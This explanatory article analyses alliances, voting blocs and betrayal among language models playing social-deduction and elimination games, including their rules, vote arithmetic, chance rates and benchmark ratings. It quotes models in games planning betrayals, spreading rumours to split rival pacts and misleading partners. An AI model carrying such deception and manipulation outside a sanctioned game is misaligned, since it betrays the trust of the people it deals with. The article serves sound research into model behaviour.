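# Alliances and voting blocs among language models in Werewolf, Avalon and elimination games

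## How the games work and what an alliance is in them

In Werewolf, Avalon, Secret Hitler and games modelled on the television show *Survivor*, players vote to remove one another or give one another power. Since at least 2023, researchers and independent developers have had large language models, the text-producing programs behind products such as ChatGPT, play these games in place of people. The games appeal to them partly because the rules determine who wins, so nobody has to grade the conversation, and the log records every promise and vote. Researchers can use them to study how models gather votes, how long their agreements last, and whether one model behaves differently from another.

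### What a player reads and writes

A language model has no memory of earlier turns beyond the text that the program running the game gives it. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 games for language models, uses one template for all of them. The template contains the player's name, the rules, the player's goal, any secret that comes with its role, the messages it may see, and the actions currently available. The model replies with a short structured text that names an action, such as a speech or a vote. Messages can be public, visible to one team or private to one player, and the program filters each player's history accordingly.

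The opening text can be very short. In the Secret Mafia example in *MINDGAMES* (2026), one player learns that it is Player 5, that it is in the Mafia with Player 2, and that it may choose its night victim from four numbered players. The player answers with a number in brackets.

A player may appear to break its word because it formatted a reply wrongly or lost track of what it had promised. He and colleagues' program treats a reply in the wrong format as no action, so a vote can go missing by mistake. Excluding one card game that caused most of these errors, models misformatted between 0.05% and 5.9% of their replies, and the smallest models did so most often. *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early Werewolf study, could not fit a whole game into the model's input, so it gave each player the latest 15 messages, a selection of older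 ones that revealed roles, and a summary the player had written itself. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), a seven-player game modelled on *Survivor*, players update a written memory after every round.

### Two families of game

In a social deduction game, players are secretly assigned to teams. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of how speaking style affects play, uses a seven-player version of Werewolf with two werewolves, three villagers, a guard who can protect one player each night, and a seer who learns one player's side each night. The werewolves know each other and choose a victim each night. Each day, the surviving players talk and vote, and the player with the most votes dies. The village wins once both werewolves are dead, and the werewolves win once they equal or outnumber the other players. The werewolves are an informed minority, meaning they know who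 is on which side while the majority has to work it out. In Avalon, The Resistance and Secret Hitler, the votes mostly decide who may act, such as who goes on a mission.

Players in an elimination game are not assigned partners. In *Elimination Game Benchmark*, by the developer lechmazur, eight models each speak once in public every round, chat privately in pairs, and then vote secretly to remove one player. When two remain, the eliminated players form a jury and choose the winner. Murphy's game works the same way, with seven players and a jury of five. He and colleagues also include a six-player *Survivor* and a six-player game called Dead Last. Dead Last has no jury, and its last three players share 100 points if they all propose the same split and get nothing otherwise.

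In Werewolf, the rules assign the werewolves to a team that wins or loses together. In an elimination game, the players are rivals who choose whether to form partnerships, and the rules don't enforce those partnerships.

### Pacts, alliances and blocs

Players make three kinds of pact. They may agree not to vote against each other (a non-vote pact) or to vote against the same target (a joint-vote pact). Two players may also promise to go to the final together, which in practice combines the other two kinds over many rounds. An alliance is one or more pacts that the players treat as lasting beyond one vote.

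These promises differ in how many rivals a player can make them to and still keep them. In a game of eight where everyone must vote, a player has seven possible targets and could keep a promise to six of them not to vote against them. But it has only one vote to offer for a joint target, and it can honestly promise a place in a two-player final to only one rival. So a promise not to vote against someone is weak evidence of closeness, and a player who has made several has not necessarily lied to anyone.

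Murphy prints a game log in which players form pacts. In the first round, the player ZJLW offers XTFR an alliance with a shared target. XTFR proposes a looser deal in which they don't vote against each other that round and both vote against whoever makes the weakest speech. ZJLW accepts. Two rounds later, both report that they have renewed the promise not to vote against each other, and by then the deal has become an alliance.

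A voting bloc is a group of players who repeatedly vote for the same target, whether or not they agreed to. In the same log, PXBB admitted to non-vote pacts with several players but insisted that they were "not a voting bloc". QSZX noticed that PXBB and XTFR used nearly the same phrases and called it "a voting bloc presenting as individual decision-making". QSZX was voted out that round with three of the five votes. PXBB and XTFR, the two finalists, each listed their votes in their closing speeches to the jury, and the lists matched in every round from the second to the fifth. They were therefore a bloc by the definition used here, whether or not they had agreed to vote together. Players can also misjudge who belongs to a bloc. FDDZ counted three votes against its ally QSZX in round two and blamed PXBB, XTFR and ZJLW, though ZJLW said it had voted for somebody else.

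### What three votes can do

Suppose eight players each vote against one other player, and the player with the most votes leaves. Three of them agree to vote against Dana. If the other five votes split two, two and one among other players, Dana leaves with three votes. She can escape only if at least three of those five votes go against one other player. Three would make a tie, and four or five would remove that player instead. Each extra vote against Dana raises the number needed to save her.

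Three coordinated votes out of eight are close to decisive when the other players don't coordinate, because the others' votes rarely converge on another target by chance. If three players voted for Dana and the other five voted at random among the seven targets open to each, Dana would leave outright about 91% of the time. The vote would tie about 8% of the time, and somebody else would leave outright less than 1% of the time.

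In a group of eight, three players who vote together lose if the other five also vote together, because the five can all vote for a member of the trio. Four votes don't guarantee an elimination either, since the other four players can force a tie. Lechmazur's rules then require statements and a new vote, followed, if the tie persists, by a comparison of all votes received so far and finally a random draw. Murphy's rules use a random draw immediately. Five votes guarantee an elimination because the other three players have too few votes to force a tie.

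The number needed for certainty falls as players leave, which makes a small group more powerful the longer it survives:

| Players left | Votes certain to remove a target | A bloc of three, if everyone else unites |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | loses a member, 3 votes to 5 |
| 7 | 4 | loses a member, 3 votes to 4 |
| 6 | 4 | ties, 3 votes to 3 |
| 5 | 3 | removes its target, 3 votes to 2 |
| 4 | 3 | removes its target, 3 votes to 1 |
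| 3 | 2 | has no outsider left |

All of this depends on the rule that most votes decide. In Dead Last, He and colleagues require a strict majority so that players have to build a coalition to eliminate anyone, which means three players out of six still need a fourth vote. In the game used in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a player is eliminated only if the votes against them reach a set threshold, and the players lose if too many of them remain after the last round. Scattered votes waste the round under a threshold, whereas in lechmazur's game they give a bloc an opening. Werewolf rules also vary. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, players may abstain, an elected sheriff's vote counts one and a half times, and nobody is eliminated after a second tie.

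### Why a pact must end, and why players make one anyway

When a game has only one winner, the members of an alliance cannot all win. In lechmazur's logs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" setting said of a four-player alliance, "Someone must be fourth in that hierarchy."

The pact can still be worth having. Suppose five players remain in a game that goes down to a final two. If every elimination were random, each player would have a 40% chance of reaching the final. If three of them vote together twice, they can remove both outsiders, who then have no chance. The pact must end by the third vote, which eliminates one of its members, but even if they draw lots to decide who goes, each has a 67% chance of reaching the final.

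Two partners who reach the last three can vote out the third player and then face the jury as rivals without either breaking a promise. Each may be tempted to betray the other before then, because each would rather face the opponent the jury likes least, who may not be the partner. In one of lechmazur's logs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet explains turning on its closest ally by saying that the ally had become too strong to meet in the final rounds.

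The jury gives players a reason not to betray their partners. A partner eliminated through a betrayal still votes on the winner, as do the other players the betrayer helped remove. Murphy points out that aggressive play can keep a player alive in the short run while alienating the jurors who decide the last round. In one of lechmazur's games, DeepSeek R1 asked the jury to vote against an opponent who had left "burned bridges". But jurors can punish only the betrayals they know about. Murphy's players vote privately, and QSZX learned a round late that PXBB had voted against it, because PXBB told it. The rules let jurors vote on the basis of loyalty, but only the experiments can show how much they care about it.

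A well-known objection to this comes from backward induction, which means reasoning from the end of a game to its beginning. Suppose everybody knows that the partners will turn on each other at the last vote. Loyalty at the vote before it then gains them nothing, so each partner does best to betray the other first. By the same reasoning, each earlier vote is also unsafe, back to the first round, so no rational player should ever trust a pact.

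Loyalty can benefit a player, so the argument's claim that it gains nothing is weak. In most rounds of an elimination game, a player has to vote against someone. Voting against an outsider is no worse for the player than voting against its partner, and it keeps the partner in the game to vote with it next round. Betrayal helps only when removing the partner is more useful than having its vote, which is seldom true with six rivals left. Two allies' interests can therefore coincide for most of the game even if neither trusts the other.

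Economists have found a related source of stability in ruling groups. *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2007) assumes that nobody can make a binding promise, so a coalition lasts only if no smaller group inside it can break away and take over. An earlier version, *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), reports that under majority rule a coalition of three can hold together but a coalition of two generally can't. In a pair of unequal power, the stronger member can remove the weaker. If two members of a trio plot against the third, the weaker plotter can see that it would be removed next, so it prefers to keep the third. This applies only partly to elimination games, where someone must be voted out every round, whereas rulers in the model may stop removing people once the coalition is in place. Fear of being next can therefore protect a trio only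 while there are outsiders to vote against.

The backward induction argument for early betrayal has two more weaknesses. The last betrayal may not help the betrayer, because the jury votes after it. Players are also uncertain about each other, and if there is a fair chance that a partner will keep its word for another round, waiting can be better than betraying first. Experiments with people support this. In the centipede game, two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing pot or passing it on. Under backward induction, the first player should take the larger share immediately. Relatively few people do, and players earn more than the theory predicts.

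So the objection doesn't show that pacts are irrational. It does predict where they should break: late, when the outsiders have run out or when a partner looks likely to win over the jury. (So Long Sucker, a game whose rules make betrayal necessary, is a harsher test.)

### Chance rates

A player can appear to keep a promise without trying to. A chance rate accounts for this by estimating how often the same result would occur if the player chose at random among its legal options.

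In a game of eight, a random voter spares any one named ally six times in seven, or 86%, and hits any one named target one time in seven, or 14%. So a player who keeps 86% of its pacts not to vote for an ally has done no better than chance, but keeping 86% of its pacts to vote for a shared target would be far better than chance. The two chance rates get closer as players leave. He and colleagues, whose *Survivor* and Dead Last games start with six players and stop at three, put the rates at 73% for sparing a declared ally and 25% for voting the way a player has urged others to vote.

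Their results are easy to misread without those chance rates. Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google, spared its declared allies 79% of the time, which is barely above chance and based on only 34 cases. It followed its own calls for a joint vote 59% of the time, which is more than double the chance rate and based on 137 cases. This is better evidence that it follows through on joint votes than that it is loyal to allies, although the raw percentages suggest the opposite. GPT-5-mini, the strongest of their ten models, spared its allies in 98% of 322 cases, which luck does not explain.

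Agreement in votes should be compared with chance before it is taken as evidence of a voting bloc. The player who goes out is by definition the one with the most votes, so even random ballots agree to some extent. In He and colleagues' *Survivor*, 78% of ballots named the player who went out that round, compared with 55% when they simulated random voting. With the discussion phase removed, the models reached 62%, so discussion accounts for most of the 23-point gap.

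### Skill ratings

Researchers compare how well models play by fitting a skill rating, a number that ranks players relative to the opponents they met. The best-known system is Elo, from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. A player with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for every loss. He et al. apply this to a table of six by treating every pair of players as a match won by the player with the higher score.

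Lechmazur applies TrueSkill to the whole order of finish, while Murphy applies a Plackett–Luce model using only the winner of each game. A player who stays loyal to an ally and always comes second would therefore do well in lechmazur's ranking and badly in Murphy's.

These Elo ratings are relative. He and colleagues fix the average at 1,000, so adding weak models to the pool would raise the other models' ratings without changing how they play. For a more stable baseline, they also ran a scripted player that moves at random and measured the models' distance from it. The median model was rated 121 Elo points above the random player in *Survivor* and Dead Last combined, and 205 points above it in the hidden-role games.

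The pool of opponents also matters more in voting games than in chess, because the players in an elimination game choose who stays. A model whose style its opponents happen to trust will collect allies and jury votes, but the same style might get it removed first in a different group. Murphy concedes that his ratings don't account for these effects, which he says are probably not negligible. Liu, Gemp and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a related weakness in Elo-based rankings generally, which is that redundant data can bias them.

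He and colleagues tested whether ratings depended on opponents by refitting each model's rating against only the strong, the middling or the weak ones. Ratings moved by only 8 points on average, which suggests little dependence. But the test pooled 18 competitive games, and only 6% of the episodes came from *Survivor* and Dead Last. Those two games also gave the least stable ranking of any group. When the same models played *Survivor* twice from the same seats, the winner changed 73% of the time. If all six players had equal chances, the winner would change 83% of the time, so a single game is very weak evidence of which models play well.

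## The Elimination Game: eight models, private chats and a jury

One game is weak evidence of who plays well, so the Elimination Game is run many times. In the table that lechmazur published in March 2025, 24 models fill 9,793 seats, or about 1,220 eight-player games. That is enough to rank the models roughly. The results are much less useful for measuring how long pacts last, because the benchmark counts a vote against anyone the voter has chatted with as a betrayal, whatever the two agreed.

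### One round, step by step

The players know each other only as P1 to P8. Each round, every player first makes a public statement of up to 80 words. Each player then ranks the others as partners for a private chat, and the program forms pairs. Partners exchange messages three times, with limits of 70, 50 and then 30 words. Everyone then votes in secret and gives a brief reason, and the player with the most votes leaves. After six rounds, two players remain.

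Tight word limits allow each player at most 230 words a round, or 1,380 by the time two players remain, not counting pleas during ties. Thirty words is enough to confirm a target and little else. MiniMax-Text-01 used fewer to direct a partner's vote: "on my count: 3...2...1... Execute. P1 is out."

Private chats have only two players, so a bloc of three has to be built through separate conversations. In one log, DeepSeek R1 offered to talk to P6 while its partner talked to P3. Each member then depends on someone else's account of a chat it didn't see, which makes it easy to lie. Claude 3.7 Sonnet told P5 that P6 had just proposed eliminating P5 and going to the final with Claude. This may have been true, but P5 couldn't check, because it could see only its own chats and the public record, and P6 would presumably have denied it either way.

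Other players can't read a private chat, but either partner can repeat what was said in it. In several logs Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with or without its "thinking" setting, complains that a partner or rival has shared its private messages, and in one case that P2 has made them public. In another log it withdraws such an accusation, calling it a misunderstanding. The player who first proposes a plan in writing therefore takes a risk that the player who only agrees to it can partly avoid.

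If a second vote fails to break a tie, the tied player that has received the most votes over the whole game is eliminated. Suppose three players remain and each receives one vote, which would happen a quarter of the time if they voted at random. If nobody then changes its vote, votes from earlier rounds decide who misses the final. A bloc that fails to remove a player therefore still puts that player at a disadvantage in later ties. In one log, Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking expressed concern that the votes against it had reached four, which was a valid concern under this rule.

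Both finalists make a statement before the six jurors vote to eliminate one of them. The jurors can split evenly, so the final may also need a tie-break.

### How players ask for votes

Some pacts start as promises of safety. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in what reads like a note to itself, called P6's offer of a "mutual safety agreement" a "pretty standard opening move". Later deals tend to combine an agreement on whom to vote out with a plan to reach the final two together. DeepSeek R1, for example, confirmed a vote against P3 and told its partner that they would be the final two.

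Players often try to split other pacts to get votes from outside their own. GPT-4o suggested hinting to one member of a pair that the other would soon turn on it. OpenAI's o1 proposed telling both members that the other had a separate plan for the final. Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking asked a member of a trio which of the three would become expendable once Claude had gone. Claude didn't have to invent a rumour, because a trio must lose a member before the final.

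Players can offer each other praise, but not money as they can in the same developer's Buyout Game. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed to vote against P8 if P1 promised to tell the jury that Gemini had masterminded an earlier elimination. Gemini would have to vote first and rely on P1 to keep its promise at the end of the game.

Players sometimes plan to betray an ally while they still need that ally's vote. When P6 was committed to voting against P3, DeepSeek R1 told another partner to "keep P6 trusting until we pivot". The voting arithmetic predicts this kind of late break, because P6 is useful while P3 is still in the game and an obstacle afterwards. Llama 3.3 70B gave a less calculated reason for voting against P2, writing that their alliance had "run its course".

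The victim may have trouble working out what happened. When P3 was eliminated instead of P2, the intended target, Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that P7 might have switched sides. A rival bloc, or an ally who named the wrong player by mistake, can also produce a result like that.

Players sometimes lose allies because they confuse names or forget who has left the game. In the logs, they propose voting against people who are already gone, which even a loyal partner can't do, and their partners have to correct them. DeepSeek R1 began one message by pointing out that P2 had left the round before, and suggested targeting P6 or P8 instead. GPT-4.5 Preview had to remind a partner that it was P6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke off one alliance because its partner kept losing track of the game. When another player mentioned a target who had already left, Claude 3.7 Sonnet suspected that it might be "confused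 or playing both sides".

None of these lines was chosen at random. Lechmazur prints its quotations under a heading that calls them entertaining. Dozens come from DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro, but only one comes from GPT-4.5 Preview, the model at the top of the table. The blog post *A Game of Bots* (2025) uses a command to draw 100 messages at random from the logs, but then has a language model pick out the three scariest. The same blogger's replay tool, *Elimination Game*, sorts quotations into twelve kinds of "scary" behaviour, with an example of each.

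Such quotations are good evidence that a model can make a particular move, but they reveal little about how often it does, which has to be counted. If every player makes one public statement a round and each partner writes once per private exchange, a full game contains about 120 messages, and 1,220 games contain about 150,000. A move that appeared in one of every thousand messages would still provide about 150 examples to quote.

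### Betrayal of chat partners

The benchmark's "buddy betrayal" chart shows how often each model betrays any private chat partner, and a companion chart shows how often each model is the victim. Lechmazur gives no formula for either, but the reasons collected under these headings are for voting to eliminate someone, so a betrayal here is a vote against a player the voter has chatted with in private.

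Such a vote need not break a promise, because players also chat with players they intend to remove. In *A Game of Bots*, Alibaba's Qwen Max agreed with one partner to target P6 first and said it would "test P6 subtly in private". If it then voted against P6, the chart would record a betrayal even if it had promised P6 nothing. Gemini 2.0 Pro turned down a last-minute deal from P5, telling P5 that the offer sounded like a trap and that it was staying with P4 and P7. Qwen QwQ-32B told P3 that eliminating P3 was "non-negotiable", so it would have kept its word if it then voted against P3.

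The measure also misses some broken promises. If two partners agree to vote against P3 and one votes against P5 instead, that player has broken the pact and perhaps saved P3. The chart doesn't show a betrayal, because the player didn't vote against its partner.

How long each model survives also distorts the comparison between models. A player who had one chat partner a round and voted at random would vote against that partner 14% of the time with eight players left, and 50% of the time with three. The average is 27% over all six rounds, but 15% over the first two. A model that usually gets far would therefore look more treacherous than one that usually leaves early, even if both ignored their chats. The difference grows if the count includes partners from earlier rounds, because a player who reaches the final three and has chatted with both rivals has to vote against a chat partner.

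The victims' chart has a similar weakness. A model that everyone votes against will get votes from its chat partners too. Comparing how often partners and other players vote against it would be more useful, since that would show whether the chats protect it.

To count broken promises, a researcher would need the text of each promise, the partner's reply and a record of who voted for whom, and would have to decide what each promise covered. "Stay united", which Amazon Nova Pro wrote to a partner, could mean agreeing not to vote against each other, agreeing to vote together, or nothing definite. A promise may also expire after one round, depend on a third player's vote, or be openly withdrawn before the vote. The researcher would then need to compare the rate at which players keep promises with the rate expected by chance.

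The logs contain the messages, and the replay tool shows votes as red lines and active alliances as green ones, which is close to the comparison a researcher would want. The chat-partner charts are better read as a measure of how often players vote against someone they have chatted with privately.

### What the table shows

The main ranking uses TrueSkill, which gives each model a rating and an uncertainty. Ratings start at 5 and change after each game based on the model's finishing position and its opponents. The order in which games are processed can affect the ratings, so the program goes through them several times in random order.

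The table also lists points, which are easier to interpret. They fit a scale on which the first player out gets 0, each higher place adds a seventh, and the winner gets 1. On that scale, a model's points per game are the average share of opponents it outlasted, which can be used to calculate its average finishing place.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Uncertainty | Games | Opponents outlasted | Average place |
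|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 Preview | 6.675 | 0.277 | 306 | 62% | 3.7 |
| 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 6.664 | 0.296 | 273 | 61% | 3.7 |
| 3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.320 | 0.228 | 458 | 60% | 3.8 |
| 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.029 | 0.278 | 301 | 57% | 4.0 |
| 5 | DeepSeek R1 | 5.682 | 0.234 | 434 | 54% | 4.2 |
| 8 | DeepSeek-V3 | 5.433 | 0.227 | 451 | 53% | 4.3 |
| 20 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 4.264 | 0.229 | 454 | 46% | 4.8 |
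| 22 | Qwen QwQ-32B | 3.507 | 0.411 | 144 | 40% | 5.2 |
| 23 | Qwen 2.5 Max | 3.262 | 0.300 | 266 | 38% | 5.3 |
| 24 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.222 | 0.228 | 459 | 38% | 5.4 |

The best model finished between third and fourth on average, and the worst between fifth and sixth. A player doing no better than chance would average 4.5. In TrueSkill, a model's performance in any one game varies around its rating. The spread is set to 4.17 here, which is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest ratings. Under TrueSkill's formula, GPT-4.5 Preview would outlast Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 72% of the games they played together.

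The top two models are effectively tied, because their ratings differ by 0.011 and each has an uncertainty of nearly 0.3. The bottom three are also too close to order. The top two clearly rank above the bottom three, at least against this set of opponents. The set changed over time, as GPT-4.5 Preview joined on 2 March 2025 and QwQ-32B a week later, and some games included versions of models that could take notes. Models that joined later therefore faced different opponents from those that had played since the start.

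If DeepSeek R1 counts as the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, the table includes three models both with and without extended reasoning, in which the model works through a problem at length before it replies. The reasoning version ranks higher each time, but the gap is clearly larger than the uncertainties only for Gemini 2.0 Flash (4.26 against 3.22). Reasoning may help players remember who is left and plan what to conceal, but GPT-4.5 Preview came first without it and QwQ-32B came third from last with it.

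Voters' stated reasons explain little of the ranking. According to the summaries, players removed Gemini 2.0 Flash for aggressive questioning and strong alliance-building. They also removed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came third, for building influential alliances. In the first round, some players voted against Amazon Nova Pro because it seemed to lack adaptability, while chat partners gave adaptability as a reason for voting against Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models have to write a reason with every vote, and in the first round they have very little to base one on.

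Other charts show how often each model finishes in each place, wins, leaves first, and wins after reaching the final two. The placings show differences that an average hides. A model that came first in half its games and last in the other half would average 4.5, the same as one that always finished near the middle. By chance, a model would win one game in eight and leave first equally often. Both measures appear as counts in the chart titles, and raw counts would tend to be higher for MiniMax-Text-01, which played 502 games, than for QwQ-32B, which played 144.

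A model's win rate in the final two, which has to average 50% across all finalists, is the closest measure of how well it persuades a jury. But a finalist may have helped choose its opponent, so a model that votes out popular rivals earlier could win most of its finals with mediocre speeches.

Players disagree about whether juries reward betrayal. In an exchange that *A Game of Bots* reprints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet urges Claude 3.5 Sonnet to vote against its ally P7, arguing that the move would turn it from "loyal partner to strategic mastermind" in others' eyes. The summaries of jurors' reasons suggest that juries prefer loyalty. Jurors rejected Llama 3.3 70B as the more self-serving and cutthroat finalist, and Mistral Large 2 for putting short-term gains ahead of trust. But these summaries describe only losing finalists, and the winners may have betrayed just as many players. Closing speeches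 are also full of appeals to integrity, which jurors may have repeated. A proper test would compare both finalists' records of broken promises with the jury's votes.

The ranking is out of date because its models come from 2024 and early 2025, several generations before those of October 2026. The project continued for some time. By 12 April 2025, when *A Game of Bots* appeared, the logs included a GPT-4o version from late March that is not in the table. In January 2026, SourcePulse's *elimination_game*, a page that tracks the project's code repository, showed a change made four days earlier.

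### Taking away the private chats

Lechmazur also ran a version with only public statements and ranked its models by TrueSkill. Without private chats, a player whom others propose to vote out together can read the proposal and organise a defence. Two rivals will also both notice if a player promises them the same final place. Promises not to vote against someone should be less affected, because making one in public doesn't warn a particular victim.

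A second leaderboard can't show whether any of this happens, because the ratings could stay the same even if every bloc broke up. It can show which models gain or lose when the private chats are removed. But if the public statement keeps its 80-word limit, removing the chats also cuts the number of words players can write each round by about two-thirds, so a change in the results might come from less talk overall rather than the loss of private talk.

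The ballots would be more informative, because a researcher could compare how often the same pairs of players vote together in consecutive rounds with and without private chats, and compare both rates with random voting. Giving players in the public version 230 words each would equalize the amount of talk. If pairs still voted together less often without private chats, the loss of privacy would be the likely reason.

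## Agent Island: private pacts in a seven-player elimination game

In a funding proposal from early 2026, Murphy, a research manager at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, described Agent Island as a five-player game of speeches and votes, with private talk as a possible addition. In the study he published that May, the game has seven players, who talk privately every round. He ran 999 games with 49 models and rated the models on who won. His main published evidence of how players make and break pacts is a set of long extracts from a single game.

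Murphy wanted a test that would stay informative. Most tests of language models are fixed lists of questions, which stop being useful once the best models answer nearly all of them correctly or the questions turn up in training data. A game against other models has no maximum score and no answer key to memorise. He concedes that the game could still become uninformative if new models stopped getting better at it, because the leaders would then trade wins.

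### The rules

Each player goes by an arbitrary four-letter label, such as PXBB, that doesn't reveal which model it is. Each round starts with private conversations. The players then give speeches in random order, arguing that they should stay. Later speakers can read the earlier speeches. The vote and the jury then work much as in lechmazur's game, except that the program immediately breaks ties at random. Five rounds of voting leave two finalists and a jury of five.

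Players have more room to negotiate than in lechmazur's game. FDDZ's speech in round three of the published game runs to more than 200 words, while lechmazur's game allows only 80. A player can also make pacts with two partners in the same round, as XTFR did with ZJLW and PXBB, and so line up a group of three before a vote.

### How the ratings work

The Plackett–Luce model gives each player a skill, written λ, which is a positive number. A player's chance of winning is its own skill divided by the sum of all the skills at the table:

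P(player i wins) = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₇)

A player with a skill of 5.64 facing six players with a skill of 1 each would win 5.64 / 11.64 of its games, or about 48%. If all seven had the same skill, each would win one game in seven. Only the ratios between skills matter, so doubling every skill would leave these win rates unchanged.

The general model fills each further place in a ranking by repeating the same draw among the remaining players. Caron, Teh and Murphy (2014), in *Bayesian nonparametric Plackett-Luce models for the analysis of preferences*, applied it to rankings by 53,757 people of up to ten Irish degree programmes each. (The third author is a different Murphy.) They also describe the model as a race in which every runner's time is random and more skilled runners tend to be faster. The model adjusts for the strength of a player's opponents because races between fast runners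 end sooner, so losing one is weaker evidence that a runner is slow.

Murphy fits a Bayesian version, which starts with a wide range of plausible skills for each language model and uses the game results to narrow it. The table gives the average of each narrowed range and the interval that contains the skill with 95% probability, if the statistical model's assumptions hold.

| Rank | Model | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Wins | Share won |
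|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 | 5.64 | 3.73–7.97 | 152 | 68 | 45% |
| 2 | GPT-5.2 | 3.10 | 2.07–4.57 | 249 | 77 | 31% |
| 3 | GPT-5.3-codex | 2.86 | 1.84–4.21 | 246 | 69 | 28% |
| 4 | GPT-5.4 | 2.52 | 1.69–3.60 | 254 | 68 | 27% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.07 | 1.38–3.05 | 268 | 58 | 22% |
| 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.77 | 1.11–2.76 | 193 | 35 | 18% |
| 14 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.13 | 0.72–1.72 | 275 | 37 | 13% |
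| 28 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.59 | 0.35–0.95 | 289 | 22 | 8% |
| 42 | DeepSeek R1 (0528 version) | 0.26 | 0.05–0.65 | 52 | 2 | 4% |

GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games. It would have won about 22 by chance, and luck is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. Its 45% win rate is close to the 48% in the worked example, and the formula gives 45% if its six opponents had an average skill of about 1.16.

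GPT-5.5 must be good at surviving the votes as well as winning over juries. A player has to reach the final to win, so GPT-5.5 reached it at least 68 times, while a player who survived at random would have reached it about 43 times. These counts don't show how much of its lead comes from pacts, since a player can also survive by giving good speeches or seeming harmless.

GPT-5.5 is almost certainly better than GPT-5.2. Their skill intervals overlap, but Murphy's interval for the difference between them runs from 0.85 to 4.61. Even so, when one of the two wins a game they both play, the estimated chance that the winner is GPT-5.5 is only about 64%. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-codex are too close to rank.

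Models that played few games are hard to rank. GPT-5.2 Pro ranks seventh after winning two of its five games, but its interval is wide enough to put it anywhere from second to about 39th. OpenAI's o3 won 26% of its 46 games, more than Claude Opus 4.7's 22%, but has a lower rating (1.50 against 2.07). o3 may have met weaker opponents, or its small number of games may have made its rating depend more on the rating model's starting assumptions.

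OpenAI made the top four models, but some of its other models rank much lower. GPT-5.3-chat has a rating of 1.06, less than half that of GPT-5.3-codex, and o4-mini won none of its 30 games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fourth of 24 in lechmazur's table but is 28th of 49 in Agent Island, where it won about half as often as it would by chance. Newer opponents probably explain much of the drop, and Agent Island counts only wins.

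The formula assumes that the ratio between two players' chances of winning stays the same whoever else is playing. GPT-5.5 should then win 1.8 times as often as GPT-5.2 whether the other five are strong or weak, trusting or suspicious. That assumption suits a race better than a game in which the other players vote on who stays. If they tended to unite against the player who looked most dangerous, GPT-5.5 might do worse than GPT-5.2 against perceptive players and much better against careless ones. Murphy found one effect of this kind in the final votes, where jurors lean towards finalists from their own maker. The ratings are best read as averages over the groups of players these models happened to face.

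### The published game, round by round

The published game had seven players, and PXBB won. Murphy doesn't disclose which models played. He prints the ballots for round three, and readers can work out most of the other votes from what the players said later.

| Player | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PXBB | FDDZ | QSZX | QSZX | FDDZ | ZJLW |
| XTFR | WGWF | QSZX | QSZX | FDDZ | ZJLW |
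| ZJLW | WGWF | HQKM | QSZX | unknown | unknown |
| FDDZ | unknown | HQKM (inferred) | ZJLW | unknown | out |
| QSZX | HQKM | HQKM | XTFR | out | |
| HQKM | unknown | QSZX (inferred) | out | | |
| WGWF | unknown | out | | | |
| **Who left** | **WGWF** | **HQKM** | **QSZX** | **FDDZ** | **ZJLW** |

In round one, XTFR and ZJLW agreed to spare each other and to vote together against the weakest speaker. They made this pact before the speeches, so they couldn't yet name a target. Both then voted against WGWF, who was eliminated. This is only mild evidence of coordination, because each had five possible targets after ruling out the other, and they would have matched one time in five by chance. FDDZ and QSZX also agreed not to vote against each other. PXBB cast the only vote against FDDZ, and later told FDDZ so.

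In round two, XTFR and ZJLW voted differently. Their deal allowed this because it required them to vote together only in round one.

QSZX said afterwards that it had received three of the six votes. It survived and HQKM left, so HQKM must have received three as well, and the program must have broken the tie at random.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on FDDZ's claim that the three votes against QSZX came from PXBB, XTFR and ZJLW. PXBB and XTFR both said they had voted that way, but ZJLW said it had voted against HQKM. If FDDZ were right, only FDDZ and QSZX would have been left to vote against HQKM, unless HQKM voted against itself, and two votes wouldn't have been enough to remove it. So if QSZX had the count right, ZJLW was telling the truth, and the third vote against QSZX came from HQKM. ZJLW's vote then kept QSZX in the game, because if ZJLW had voted with its partner XTFR, QSZX would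 have lost by four votes to two.

**Round three.** Five players remained. PXBB and XTFR were working together, FDDZ and QSZX were allies, and ZJLW had the deciding vote.

QSZX accused PXBB and XTFR in its speech of coordinating their messages, then voted against XTFR. That was unlikely to win over ZJLW, whose oldest pact was with XTFR. FDDZ had spoken privately with ZJLW that round without making a pact. It voted against ZJLW, citing ZJLW's supposed part in the round-two attack among its reasons, although ZJLW had saved FDDZ's ally one round earlier. ZJLW voted with PXBB and XTFR, and QSZX was eliminated with three votes to one each for XTFR and ZJLW.

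PXBB may have broken a promise in this round. QSZX said that the two of them had just agreed not to vote against each other, but PXBB voted against QSZX. The other three remaining players also described pacts with PXBB. XTFR reported renewing one that round, FDDZ had one from round two but wasn't sure it still applied, and ZJLW referred to a similar understanding. PXBB had to vote against one of these four players, so it could not have kept all four promises if they were all in force.

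In round four, PXBB and XTFR both voted against FDDZ, who was eliminated. PXBB told the jury that FDDZ had been treating similar speeches as proof of a bloc. FDDZ was the second player in a row to be eliminated after accusing others of coordinating.

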